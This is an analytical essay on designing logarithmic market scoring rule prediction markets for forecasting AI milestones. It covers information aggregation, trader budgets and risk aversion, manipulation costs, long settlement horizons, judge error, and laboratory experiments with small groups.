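That argument fails if no single trader can tell that the price is wrong. Suppose a contract pays $1 if exactly one of two laboratories enters a competition. Each laboratory independently has a 50% chance of entering, and each of two traders knows a different laboratory's decision. Knowing one decision still leaves a 50% chance that exactly one laboratory enters. If the price starts at 50 cents, neither trader has a reason to trade, although together they know the answer. This adapts Ostrovsky's example of a non-separable contract to AI.

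Ana and Ben's contract is separable because it pays in only one of the four possible situations. Its price does come to reflect what both of them know, but only after Ana's last trade. An operator who needed the forecast earlier, in time to prepare, would have seen a price that left out what Ana knew. The theorem also assumes that traders start from the same beliefs about the world and can work out what each other's trades imply. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* notes that experiments consistently find most people manage no more than two steps of that kind of reasoning.

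### Small budgets, caution and vague beliefs

A trader without enough money has to stop before the price reaches q. If b is $1,000 and the price of "yes" is 50%, a trader who believes "yes" is 90% likely but has only $100 can move the price to 54.8%. Five such traders can move it to 69.7%, and it would take 17 to reach 90%.

Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues (2022), in *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets*, studied an LMSR forecasting project whose organisers had avoided this problem by setting b at 150 and giving every participant 1,000 points, enough for one person to push a price from 50% to above 99.9%. The researchers also examined LMSR markets in which experts had bet on whether published experiments would replicate. Budgets there were much smaller relative to b, and price changes reflected only a fraction of traders' disagreement with the price.

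Caution has a similar effect. Hanson observes that moving the price further means taking on more risk, and that everyone eventually prefers to stop. In theory, the operator can avoid this by paying in lottery tickets for a fixed prize, since traders who want the best chance of winning have no reason to be cautious about tickets. Time may also help, as Chen and Pennock report a proof by Iyer, Johari and Moallemi that cautious traders with separate clues still pool all their information in the long run, in any market maker with smooth prices and a limited loss. But the price is only certain to reach the right value if at least one trader is indifferent to risk.

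Many people also cannot give a single probability for an AI milestone, only a range such as 10% to 40%. A trader who judges every bet by the worst probability in that range will sell "yes" if its price is above 40%, buy it if the price is below 10%, and otherwise do nothing. If the operator opens the market at 50%, this trader moves the price to 40%. If it opens at 5%, the trader moves it to 10%, and if it opens at 25%, the trader leaves it there. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019), in *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity*, show that such traders can stop a market from pooling information even when Ostrovsky's condition holds, and that the opening price can then affect the final price. Participants' trading in their experiment supported this.

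### Traders with something else at stake

Some traders have stakes outside the market. An employee whose shares would rise sharply if the company's model passed a test might buy "no" as insurance, which lowers the price even though the employee's forecast hasn't changed. Others may care about the price itself, perhaps because investors or journalists watch it.

Even a modest outside interest can shift a thin market a long way. Suppose a trader believes that "yes" is 20% likely, b is $1,000, and somebody will pay the trader $10 for each percentage point of the final price. The trader maximises expected profit plus this payment by moving the price to about 45%, the square root of their true belief. The market's incentives still affect the trader's choice, but they are too weak to keep the price at 20%.

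A trader may also be able to influence the event. Chen and Pennock give the example of a company market on when software will be finished, in which a developer could bet on a late date and then work slowly. They describe a solution by Shi, Conitzer and Guo, who allow each person only one trade and choose scoring rules under which nobody gains by harming the company. The worst-case cost of these rules grows in proportion to the number of traders, so they might be affordable for five people but would be expensive for a whole workforce.

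*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) analyses a market where two people bet on an outcome that their own votes determine. One trades first, and the second might not trade at all. If the second is unlikely to trade, the price reflects the outcome the first expects. If the second is likely to trade, the first sets a price that lets both of them profit, and they vote accordingly. In one example with a quadratic scoring rule, this collusion begins once the second person's chance of trading exceeds about 5%. Two people trading on an AI question could face a similar temptation if they also decide whether a model is submitted to the benchmark.

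### What it costs to push the price

The proof that honest trading pays also gives the cost of dishonest trading. Suppose "yes" stands at 20%, which is correct, and a manipulator wants to move it to 50%. With b at $1,000, this takes $470 worth of contracts. The manipulator has an 80% chance of losing the full $470 and a 20% chance of making a $916 profit, for an average loss of $193. This loss is b times the relative entropy of 20% from 50%, and it equals the expected profit of a trader who knows the correct probability and moves the price back.

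If a corrector is watching, the manipulator loses $193 to the corrector and distorts the price only briefly. Repeated attempts add to the corrector's income and might attract traders who would otherwise have ignored the question. If nobody is watching, the price stays at 50% until the market closes. In a thin market, whether the price is corrected may depend on one person.

The corrector also needs more cash than the manipulator. Moving the price from 50% back to 20% puts $916 at risk, almost twice what the manipulator spent. The difference is larger for unlikely events. If the true probability is 1%, a manipulator can raise the price to 10% with $95, for an average loss of $71. Correcting the price means risking $2,303 to earn the same $71 on average, a 3% return before accounting for the wait until the market resolves. An exaggerated probability of an AI disaster could easily persist in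 such a market, even if every trader knew it was exaggerated.

Correctors may also be unsure whether a price move was manipulation. Suppose someone buys until the price rises from 20% to 50%, and a trader who had agreed with 20% thinks it equally likely that the buyer had real news justifying 50% or had no news. The trader's belief is now 35%. Moving the price there earns an expected $46, instead of the $193 the trader would expect from moving it back to 20% if sure the buyer had no news. It also leaves the price 15 points too high if the buyer had none. In a market with hundreds of traders, many others would probably have seen any real news, and the trader could watch what they did, but in a market with five there may be nobody else to watch.

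The cost of manipulation rises in proportion to b. At b = $40,000, moving the price from 20% to 50% costs an average of $7,700, though a trader correcting the price now has to put up over $36,000. Chen and colleagues describe the experimental evidence on manipulation as mixed, and the studies they cite used order books, which have no market maker to set the cost.

### Choosing b for five traders and for a hundred

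A larger b has the benefits for the forecast described so far, but it requires a larger budget from the operator and can also make the forecast less accurate. *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues, 2017) splits the gap between the market price and the true probability into three parts.

Sampling error occurs because each trader has a noisy estimate of the truth, and a small group's errors do not fully cancel. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of traders, whatever the value of b. Market-maker bias occurs because cautious traders stop buying or selling before the price reaches what they believe, which leaves it too close to the opening price. When b is small, this bias grows in proportion to b. Convergence error occurs because the price keeps moving as people trade, so at any moment it is skewed towards the most recent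 trader's belief. This error fades more slowly when b is small.

The researchers model traders who are all cautious in the same mathematical way but to different degrees. A trader's degree of caution can be expressed as a risk tolerance in dollars. Roughly speaking, someone with a tolerance of $200 would just accept a coin flip that wins $200 or loses $100. For a yes/no question that opens at 50%, their equations then reduce to a simple rule about log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)):

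log-odds of the settled price = average log-odds of the traders · T / (T + b),

where T is the traders' combined risk tolerance. The market maker acts like one more participant, with a risk tolerance of b, who always believes the opening price. Keeping the bias constant therefore means raising b in proportion to T.

Suppose the true probability is 80%, the traders' beliefs average out to the truth, and each trader has a tolerance of $200. The table gives the price at which trading stops and how far, in log-odds, one newcomer moves the price towards their own belief.

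| b | Operator's loss limit | Settled price, 5 traders | Settled price, 100 traders | Share of the gap one newcomer closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $69 | 78% | 80% | 67% |
| $500 | $347 | 72% | 79% | 29% |
| $1,000 | $693 | 67% | 79% | 17% |
| $2,000 | $1,386 | 61% | 78% | 9% |

The choice of b barely affects where the price settles when there are a hundred traders, but with five, b = $1,000 leaves the settled price 13 points short of the truth. A low b brings the settled price closer to the truth but gives each new trader much more influence, and five people may need many trades to reach that price. At b = $20, they need about 35 trades, or seven each, to halve the remaining error. In the researchers' simulations, with ten traders and five outcomes, a larger b gave lower error when the market ran for a short time, and a smaller b did better as the number of trades grew.

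A market with five traders gains little from reducing the bias below two or three points, because its sampling error is larger than that. If a typical trader's estimate falls between 60% and 92% when the truth is 80%, the average of five such traders typically falls between 72% and 86%, and the average of a hundred between 78% and 82%. These ranges assume that the traders make independent errors. If all hundred rely on the same published benchmark results, their average may be no better than that of five, whatever the value of b.

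How often traders return matters as much as how many there are. If they return often, b = $100 is reasonable for the five traders, and the hundred can use $1,000 with a bias of about one point. If each person trades only once, in turn, the b that minimizes average squared error in log-odds is about $470 for five traders and $5,900 for a hundred, which limits the operator's loss to about $330 and $4,100. Even at $470, the last of the five traders has 30% of the influence on the final price, and the opening price has 17%. If the operator has good reason to trust the opening price, a larger b is better because it gives more weight to that price, which is in effect an extra opinion.

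In the model, everyone's information is also equally good, but evidence from Bossaerts and colleagues suggests otherwise. Their project ran for a year and a half, covered world politics, economics and epidemics, and paid out about £70,000. They looked for traders who tended to push the price back when it had moved away from where they last left it. These people's trades made prices better at separating events that happened from events that did not. Everyone else's trades, taken together, made prices worse at this, and larger trades did more harm. Expertise did not carry over from question to question. The participant who most often behaved like an informed trader did so in 64 markets but not in 42 others. With five traders, one question may have an informed trader and the next none, and the operator cannot easily tell which.

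For a small group, a market needs far more depth to reward research than to produce accurate prices. At b = $470, correcting the price from 50% to 60% earns about $9, and nobody will study a question for that. Setting b at $40,000 would pay for a day's work, but five people with a tolerance of $200 each would hardly move the price. Giving the traders more money to risk would resolve this conflict. The economist Christoph Siemroth argues that traders with larger budgets have more reason to seek information and so end up better informed, and he offers this as an explanation for why prediction markets work. If the five each had a tolerance of $20,000, the calculation that gave b = $470 would give $47,000, enough for a ten-point correction to pay for a day's research. The operator could then lose up to $32,600 on a single question.

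## Theory: payment after years, on a disputed verdict

The proof that honest trading is profitable assumes prompt payment and a correct verdict. Both assumptions may fail for a question about what AI will do by 2036. Traders' money can sit in the market for ten years, and a judge may then have to decide whether a system passed a test that nobody uses any more. The delay leaves a range of wrong prices that nobody has reason to correct, and the judge's errors change what an honest trader should bet on.

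### Prices that nobody has reason to correct

Suppose a trader believes a milestone has a 10% chance of happening by a deadline ten years away, and could earn 7% a year elsewhere. Over ten years, a dollar invested elsewhere grows to $1.97. A "yes" contract pays 10 cents on average, so it is the better investment only if it costs less than 10/1.97 = 5.1 cents. A "no" contract pays 90 cents on average, so the trader buys it only below 45.8 cents, when "yes" costs more than 54.2 cents. If "yes" costs between about 5 and 54 cents, the trader buys neither contract.

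Write G for the growth of a dollar elsewhere, here 1.97, and q for the trader's belief. The trader leaves alone every price between

q/G and 1 − (1 − q)/G.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, derive the same condition as the range of beliefs at which traders stay out of the market at a given price. The range is 1 − 1/G wide whatever the trader believes. The table shows it for a belief of 10%.

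| Years to settlement | 4% a year elsewhere | 7% a year elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% to 13.5% | 9.3% to 15.9% |
| 2 | 9.2% to 16.8% | 8.7% to 21.4% |
| 5 | 8.2% to 26.0% | 7.1% to 35.8% |
| 10 | 6.8% to 39.2% | 5.1% to 54.2% |

In an LMSR market, a trader who does trade moves the price only to the nearest edge of the range, not to q. Suppose five specialists all believe the probability is 10%, they can earn 4% a year elsewhere, and the operator opens a two-year market at 50%. They push the price down to 17% and stop. If the market instead runs for ten years and they can earn 7% a year elsewhere, none of them trades at first. The price stays at the operator's 50% for about 16 months, until the top of the range falls below it.

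In an order book, the same reluctance pulls prices towards 50%. At a price of 80 cents, a buyer of "yes" ties up 80 cents and a buyer of "no" only 20, so waiting costs the "yes" buyer four times as much, and more "yes" buyers stay away. Nobody who wants 7% a year will pay more than 51 cents for a contract that pays a dollar in ten years, even if the dollar is certain.

The right rate depends on the trader. A cautious person might compare the bet with government bonds, while someone happy to own shares would want a higher return. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, estimate the return traders demand from Polymarket contracts that stayed above 90 cents for at least a week and never reversed sharply. Such outcomes are nearly certain, so most of the gap below a dollar compensates traders for waiting. For example, "no" on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025 traded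 at around 96 cents for months. The implied return averages between 3% and 7% a year, depending on how strictly the study selects the highest prices. It also includes some compensation for remaining doubt and for the risk that the platform fails.

### Selling before the end

Traders can sell a contract before its ten years are up, a possibility that Page and Clemen acknowledge their model leaves out. Suppose a careless purchase lifts the price from 10% to 20%. If other traders will push it back within a month, someone can buy "no" at 80 cents, sell it at 90, and make 12.5% in that month.

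But the plan needs those other traders, and 20% is well inside the range where each of them would leave the price alone. In a market with hundreds of people, some trade for fun and some accept a low return. The most patient trader with money to spare sets the limits of the range there, but a market of five may have no such trader.

Expected news doesn't help much either, because whoever buys the contract next will also have to wait. If a forthcoming paper will convince everyone that the chance is 40%, traders who want a 7% annual return will still buy "yes" only up to about 20%, so a trader who reads the paper early will also stop buying there.

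Two details narrow the range. First, a question that asks whether something will happen by a deadline can usually settle as soon as it happens. If the milestone, should it come at all, is equally likely to come at any point in the ten years, the bottom of the range rises from 5.1% to 7.3%. The top stays at 54%, because "no" can't win before the deadline. Second, people who already hold "yes" get cash at once when they sell, so a holder whose belief falls to 10% will sell at any price above the bottom of the range. This corrects an overpriced market only if the people who bought at high prices change their minds.

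*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) tested the effect of waiting with AI traders. Ten copies of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, each received $10,000 and 200 private draws from the true probability, which was 5% or 95%. They traded in an order book for ten rounds on a question that settled in either four days or two years. Over two years they could instead earn 8% safely, or an expected 20% with risk. The final price differed from the true probability by an average of 2.0 points with the short wait and 2.8 with the long one. Maresca's extension of an earlier economic model had predicted a bias of about 6 points. The wait had a much larger effect on participation, as the share of wealth that traders were willing to commit fell from 75% to 17%.

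The small error is only limited evidence that a thin LMSR market would be accurate. All ten traders were well informed, and Maresca had dropped the most cautious type because they rarely traded. An order book also has no opening price, so the first trades happened near what the traders believed. If an operator had opened an LMSR market at 50%, traders who believed the probability was 5% and wanted only the safe return would have stopped trading when the price reached 12%.

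### Interest on positions

A platform can narrow the range by paying interest on what traders hold. Suppose it pays 3.5% a year on the market value of each holding, and the holder spends the interest on more of the same contracts. That buys 3.5% more contracts each year whatever the price, so after ten years the holder has 1.41 times as many. At 7%, the G in the formula falls from 1.97 to 1.97/1.41 = 1.39, and the range for a belief of 10% narrows from 5%–54% to 7%–35%. At 4%, the range for the same belief narrows from 7%–39% to about 9.5%–14%.

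An LMSR operator can afford to pay interest on traders' contracts if it sets aside its full worst-case loss at the start. If b is $1,000 and one trader has pushed "yes" from 50% to 90%, the operator holds its own $693 and the trader's $1,609, about $2,300 in all. The trader's contracts have a market value of $1,978. The difference is b · H(p), the operator's expected remaining loss, which is never negative. Interest on the cash therefore always covers interest on the contracts at the same rate.

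Several venues now pay interest. As of December 2026, Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on cash and open positions, down from the 4.05% it announced at launch in October 2024. To qualify, customers must be in the United States and keep an average balance of at least $250. Polymarket pays 4.00%, but only on questions it selects. In March 2026 it listed 13, all about elections, political leaders or the war in Ukraine. Interactive Brokers, a brokerage, pays 3.14% on contracts from the ForecastEx exchange, which cover subjects such as the economy and the climate. Its *Learn about Forecast Markets* recommends the payment for long questions such as the size of the US national debt in 2035. All three can change their rates, so nobody can count on today's rates lasting ten years.

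In Maresca's simulation, interest equal to the safe return removed about 83% of the extra error from the long wait and raised the share of wealth in the market to 62%. The gap between the best buy and sell offers stayed more than a point wider than in the four-day market. Maresca points out that interest on market value is worse than a bond's, because a trader who pays $500 for contracts that fall to $250 then earns interest on only $250 and may still lose everything. The cheaper contracts make up for the smaller payment if a trader cares only about averages, but a cautious trader will want a discount.

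Paying interest on some questions can also hurt the others. Gebele and Matthes note that a trader can hold both "yes" and "no" on a question that pays interest and collect 4% with little risk. That may lead traders to demand a higher return on questions that pay none. According to Polymarket's list, these included every AI question.

Antweiler's *Long-Term Prediction Markets* (2012) goes further and proposes investing traders' cash in a diversified portfolio. An LMSR market can do this most simply by making all payments in shares of an index fund. The range then disappears for anyone who would have held that fund anyway, and the operator's loss limit is set in shares.

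Platforms can also return money early on questions with several outcomes. If six laboratories are competing to be first and only one can win, someone who holds a "no" contract on each of five is certain to receive at least $4. Polymarket lets holders exchange some bundles like this for the certain cash plus a "yes" contract on the sixth laboratory. Gebele and Matthes show that this divides the discount for waiting by the number of "no" contracts in the bundle. At 4% a year for ten years, a "no" that is sure to win is worth 68 cents alone, but about 93 cents in a bundle of five. Hanson's deposit rule does the same in an LMSR market if the operator asks each trader to cover only the largest possible loss on all their positions together.

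### When the milestone changes what money is worth

So far a dollar has been worth the same whether or not the milestone happens. With AI that may be false. Let v be the value of a payment after the milestone, relative to the same payment without it. Ignoring the wait, a trader then stops at

qv / (qv + 1 − q).

If a milestone made everyone so rich that an extra dollar mattered a tenth as much, a belief that it had a 10% chance of happening would give a price of 1.1%. Paying in index-fund shares can push the price the other way. If the milestone doubled share prices, the same belief would give a price of 18%.

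For human extinction, v is zero, so nobody who plans to hold "yes" until settlement will pay anything for it. A buyer of "no" can ignore the worlds in which everyone dies, because no investment pays off there, and compare returns only in the worlds where people survive. Buying "no" is therefore worthwhile whenever the price of "yes" is above 1 − 1/G, whatever the buyer believes. With a ten-year wait and a 7% annual return, that threshold is 49%. Traders who put the chance of extinction at 1% and at 60% have the same reasons to trade, and any price from zero to 49% can persist.

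The blog post *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024) describes a Manifold question on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030, which stood at 30%, and attributes that figure to the cost of tying up capital. With about seven years to go, "no" would have been worth buying at market probabilities above 38% for a bettor who wanted a 7% annual return, and above 24% for one content with 4%. Manifold's bettors use play money, so their alternative was a question on the same site that resolved sooner, which might well have returned more than either rate.

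### What the judge will say

Contracts pay on the verdict, so an honest trader moves the price to the chance that the judge will say yes, which may differ from the chance of the event. If the judge says yes in a fraction h of the cases where the milestone really happened and a fraction f of the cases where it did not, a belief of q becomes a price of

q · h + (1 − q) · f.

With h at 90% and f at 10%, a 20% belief gives a price of 0.18 + 0.08 = 26%. A 1% belief gives a price of 10.8%, more than nine-tenths of which comes from the chance of a mistaken yes. A reader who knows h and f can recover the belief q from the price, as q = (price − f)/(h − f), but readers rarely know either.

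The price can also move without any news about AI. If traders learn that the judge has become stricter, so that f falls from 10% to 2%, the 26% price should drop to under 20%. Studying the judge can therefore be as profitable as studying the technology, and in a market with five traders, one person who knows how the judge thinks may set the price. If the verdict is wrong, the operator's loss stays within its limit, but the traders who were right lose their reward.

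Vague definitions push h and f away from 100% and zero, and definitions of advanced AI vary enormously. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares two answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even with the definition fixed, reframing a question can move answers by ten to fifteen years. Narrow benchmarks avoid this trouble at first, but Sarma and colleagues report that leading ones often stop distinguishing between systems within two years of release. A ten-year question tied to one benchmark will probably still be open when the benchmark stops being useful, and the judge will then have to improvise a way to settle it.

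The verdict can also come late. On Polymarket, anyone may propose an outcome, which becomes final if nobody challenges it within two hours. A challenge can lead to a vote, and winners' money stays locked until the vote is over. Over a long horizon, the platform may also close without paying anyone. If that risk is 2% a year, the 5%–54% range widens to 4%–63%.

### Paying before the answer is known

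Some designs pay traders early, based on a substitute for the answer. *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), a plan for a worldwide forecasting system, proposes scoring forecasts for 2050 partly on substitutes and labelling the scores provisional. Substitutes are also the only option for questions that no event will settle.

The easiest substitute for a verdict is the market's own final price, but it works badly because the last trader can profit by moving it. If an LMSR market with b at $1,000 stands at 20% and contracts pay the closing price, the last trader can push the price to 50% for $470 and receive 1,386 contracts worth 50 cents each, or $693. That is a risk-free profit of $223, and pushing the price to 99% would make $1,540. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes such a market as a bubble without a fundamental value. It discusses a 2019 project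 in which people bet on whether published experiments would replicate, and which paid out at final prices because the replications took too long. The market had predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, but its participants believed they were betting on real results, so their accuracy is not evidence that paying at final prices works.

Paying on an outside panel's forecast prevents that trick. If a panel states its probability after one year and each "yes" contract pays that amount, the range of prices at which a trader with a 10% belief and a 7% annual discount rate would not trade shrinks from 5%–54% to 9%–16%. This assumes that the panel will by then know what the traders know and will report it honestly. A trader who has private evidence for 40% but expects the panel to say 25% does best by moving the price only to about 25%. In a small field, the panel may also consist of the traders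 or their colleagues, who could bet on their own future answers.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that settles on one of its own forecasts. Each person trades once. After each trade, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. Contracts pay the last person's forecast, so "yes" pays 30 cents if that person leaves the price at 30%. The last few traders (k of them) receive a flat fee instead.

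The flat fee is there because traders can be tempted to bluff. A trader whose forecast is close to the final one earns more if both are near certainty, and so gains by pushing later traders towards an extreme. If enough traders with independent evidence follow, the bluff hardly affects the final forecast and honesty earns the most. The proof assumes that traders are risk-neutral, start from the same beliefs, reason perfectly and hold evidence that is independent given the true answer. The operator's usual loss limit holds if the last forecast is the single reference. A reference that changes as trading continues would pay people sooner, but it would remove the limit on the operator's loss.

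The formula gives k, the number of later traders that guarantees honesty. If each person has a yes/no clue that is right 70% of the time, k is 6. Finer clues give traders more ways to misreport. If a clue instead comes in four grades, from strong yes to strong no, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% when the truth is yes and the reverse when it is no, k is 53.

This guarantee fails with five traders, even if their clues are yes/no, because all five would be among the last six and collect the flat fee whatever they said. The operator could recruit six trusted specialists to trade last, but it could just ask them for their forecasts instead. Traders who all follow the same benchmark results don't have independent clues, and on questions that depend on both funding and research, their clues may be informative only in combination. There is also an equilibrium in which everybody repeats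 the current price and earns nothing, though Srinivasan and colleagues consider it less plausible. They did no experiments and named empirical tests as the most important next step.

Another option is a chain of ten one-year markets, in which each market pays on the price of the next and the last pays on the actual verdict. No trader has to wait more than a year, which helps people who might need their money or distrust the platform's future. But the chain doesn't narrow the range of prices that traders leave uncorrected. Traders who want 7% for the year and believe the probability is 10% will let the last market's price stand as high as 15.9%. The market before it pays on that price, so they will let it stand as high as 21.4%, and for the first market the limit is 54.2% again. Someone could also distort the payout of any market but the last by pushing the next market's price on the day it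 counts, which costs little when few people are trading.

The links can instead be separate questions about facts, such as the score that the best system will reach on some test by the end of next year. These settle on time and without a substitute, but somebody must still estimate how the answers affect the chance of the distant milestone. Suppose the market puts the chance of reaching the score at 30%, and an analyst thinks the milestone has a 25% chance if the score is reached and 5% if it is not. The combined forecast is 11%. If the analyst had said 40% instead of 25%, the forecast would be 15.5%, and no trader has been paid to check which figure is right. Ten questions like this at b = $1,000 could cost the operator up to $6,931, and the same five people would have to divide their time and money among them.

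## Laboratory experiments with small groups

A single outcome, years from now, is very little evidence about the method that produced a forecast. If a market priced a milestone at 30% and the milestone then happened, the forecast may have been poor, or a 30% chance may have come up. Researchers avoid this problem in the laboratory by inventing the event. They set the odds, give participants private clues, and calculate the forecast that someone who had seen every clue would make. They can then measure how far the group's forecast is from that one in every round, whatever the outcome.

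### Three students and a hidden coin

*Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments* (Healy, Ledyard and colleagues, 2008) compared four ways of getting a forecast from a group of three students. In the simple task, a computer randomly picks one of two coins, which land heads 20% and 40% of the time. Each student privately sees between two and four tosses of the chosen coin, and the group forecasts the next toss. If the students see two heads in nine tosses between them, the 20% coin is 65% likely to be the chosen one, and the ideal forecast is a 27% chance of heads.

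The complex task has three coins, which land heads 20%, 40% and 40% of the time. One of the 40% coins matches the 20% coin on two tosses out of three. The computer puts the coins in a random order that nobody sees. Each student then sees three, five or seven tosses of the whole set, and the group forecasts the next toss of all three, which has eight possible results.

Inexperienced undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology played in fixed groups of three and earned about $35 each. Each group used two of four mechanisms, for eight rounds each. In the order book, students traded a contract on each result. The pari-mutuel market worked like racetrack betting. The market scoring rule was Hanson's logarithmic rule in its original form, in which students change the probabilities directly. In the repeated poll, all the students stated their probabilities and then saw the average,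 five times in total, and the final average determined everyone's pay.

| Mechanism | Distance from ideal, simple task | Distance from ideal, complex task | Rounds better than ignoring all clues, simple | Rounds better than ignoring all clues, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order book | 0.262 | 0.696 | 38% | 0% |
| Market scoring rule | 0.419 | 0.527 | 36% | 25% |
| Pari-mutuel | 0.295 | 0.605 | 39% | 4% |
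| Repeated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 | 41% | 31% |

A distance of zero would mean that the group had reached the ideal forecast. The distances can be used to rank the mechanisms within a task, but comparing them between the two tasks is not very informative because the tasks have different numbers of results.

The scoring rule came last in the simple task and second in the complex one. Its lead over the order book in the complex task is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002), and Atanasov and colleagues later found the same ranking in a live forecasting project. The evidence that the poll beats the scoring rule is much weaker, with p-values of 0.098 in the simple task and 0.324 in the complex one. If the two were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one in the complex task would still occur about a third of the time. In the abstract of *Prediction Markets* (2010), the published version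 of the study, Healy, Linardi and colleagues claim only that the poll beats the order book when information is complex.

Even the small p-values overstate the strength of the evidence. Each mechanism had 32 rounds per task, but these came from only four groups of three students who stayed together throughout. A rank test comparing four group averages with four others cannot give a p-value below about 0.03, so the researchers must have counted every round as a separate observation. The scoring rule and the poll were also tested on different students.

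The last two columns of the table are the most worrying for anyone planning a small market. Someone who knew the odds of the coins but ignored every toss would always say 30% in the simple task. No mechanism beat such a forecast in even half the rounds, and the order book never beat it in the complex task. The scoring rule opened the complex task at equal prices for all eight results, so the students had to work out the basic odds as well as interpret the tosses. An operator who knows a sensible base rate for an AI question can save the traders that work by opening the market there, though this raises the worst-case loss.

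### Why the poll did well

The main weakness of the scoring rule, according to Healy and colleagues, is that one bad player can ruin the result. The last trader sets the final price, whereas a poll averages everyone's last report. Suppose two students correctly report 28% and the third carelessly reports 90%. The poll ends at 49%. The market ends at 90% if the careless student trades last, and at 28% if another student has time to correct the price. If each student is equally likely to trade last, the average squared error is three times as large in the market as in the poll.

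The counts from the simple task fit this explanation. Under the scoring rule, the last report is the forecast, and it was worse than average in 18 of the 32 rounds. In the poll, 28 last reports were worse than average, but only eight forecasts were. The explanation works less well for the complex task, where the scoring rule ended badly in nine rounds and the poll in eight.

The order book failed in the complex task because three people could not keep eight contracts up to date. They made 2.6 trades a minute across all eight, down from 5.0 in the simple task. The two busiest contracts attracted 46% of the trades and the two quietest only 8%. Students needed no private information to price three tails and three heads, which have chances of 32% and about 5% whatever the order of the coins, yet the order book's prices for these two results were further off than those of any other mechanism.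 With the scoring rule, one student can change all eight prices in a single step. Groups that did this made smaller errors than groups that concentrated on a few results.

Bluffing was also less common under the scoring rule than in the order book. Healy and colleagues looked for students who moved the forecast away from the ideal and later moved it back, and found 14 in the order book, 12 in the pari-mutuel market, 5 under the scoring rule and 3 in the poll. In the poll, nobody gains by misleading the others, because everyone's pay depends on the same final average.

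That shared payment makes the poll more expensive. If the final average raises the probability of the result that occurs from 12.5% to 40%, each student receives ln(0.40/0.125) = $1.16, and the three together receive $3.49. Under the scoring rule, the students share $1.16 for the same improvement. With five participants, a yes/no question and b at $1,000, a poll that pays this way could cost the operator $3,466, compared with $693 for a market.

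The poll also pays all five participants equally, however much each contributes. This does no harm in the laboratory, where the experimenter gives out the clues for free. On a question about AI, finding a clue might take a day of reading, so each participant could reasonably leave the work to the other four.

By contrast, Palan, Huber and Senninger (2019) found that order-book prices were clearly more accurate than the mean and median of individual forecasts when participants knew different parts of the information needed to calculate an asset's value. Badly informed people can stay out of a market, but an average gives their forecasts as much weight as anyone else's. Participants in this experiment estimated a single number, so they did not have to divide their attention among eight contracts, and the averages lacked the poll's repeated rounds, in which people could learn from each other.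 The experiment did not include a scoring rule.

### Eight events and 256 combinations

The complex task had more possible outcomes than the order book could handle, but AI questions can have far more. Asking whether each of eight benchmarks will be beaten by the end of next year gives 256 possible combinations of answers. *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets* (Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida, 2009) describes an experiment of this size, with six people and eight related events, and a smaller one with three people and three events.

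One experiment compared a simple market for each event with two kinds of market in which people could bet on any combination of events. One was a call market, which collects bets for a while and then matches them all at once, and the other used an automated market maker. The experiment also included people who worked alone and reported probabilities under a scoring rule, and their reports were combined using two formulas.

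Simple markets on eight events produce eight probabilities, but a full forecast of the combinations takes 255. A trader who knows only that two of the events tend to happen together can bet on that in a combinatorial LMSR market, but not in the simple markets, because it doesn't make either event more likely. If every combination opens at the same price, the operator's maximum loss is the same as for the eight simple markets combined, because b · ln(256) equals 8 · b · ln(2).

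Hanson (2008), in *Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, wrote that laboratory experiments had confirmed the feasibility and accuracy of such markets for up to millions of numbers. Hanson invented the mechanism and helped run the experiment, and whether a market counts as accurate depends heavily on what it is compared with. In the experiment by Healy and colleagues with eight possible outcomes, the scoring rule came closer to the ideal forecast than the order book did, but in three rounds out of four it was less accurate than a forecast that ignored every clue. When six people have to fill in 255 numbers, each has more than 40 to consider.

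### A market maker that learns from trades

An LMSR program doesn't estimate the probability of an event itself. It moves the price by the same amount whether or not the buyer is an expert, and it gives the thousandth trade as much weight as the first. In *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making*, Brahma, Das and Magdon-Ismail (2010) built an alternative program that uses trades as evidence about the probability.

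The program represents the contract's likely value as a bell-shaped curve. When someone buys at the quoted price, it infers that the buyer's estimate is higher, so it shifts the curve up and narrows it. If someone asks for a price and then declines, it infers that the person's estimate lies between the displayed price and the quoted one. As the curve narrows, each trade moves the price less, which can make the price slow to respond to news. To prevent this, the program repeatedly checks whether its last five or ten trades would be more likely if its uncertainty were twice as large. If so, it doubles the uncertainty, and the price can move quickly again.

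The researchers had the same students trade against both programs at the same time. The students watched a ball move randomly around a grid. One market paid according to the chance that the ball would reach the right edge before the left, and the other according to the chance that it would reach the bottom edge before the top. Each program ran one market, and the researchers swapped them between sessions. There were six sessions of about ten minutes, with nine to 17 students in each.

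The learning program made more money than LMSR in five of the six sessions, and its prices were usually more accurate. In one session, 17 students saw the ball for two minutes and then traded for ten. The LMSR price was typically 14.4 points from the true value, and the learning program's was 2.2 points from it. In another session, where the true value was 85%, the errors were 11.2 points for LMSR and 1.5 for the learning program.

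Much of the LMSR error came from a price that never settled. With b set at 125, an average trade of 40 contracts moved a price of 50% to 58% if it was a purchase, or to 42% if it was a sale. As long as the students disagreed, each pulled the price towards their own estimate. A larger b would have steadied the price but raised the market maker's possible loss.

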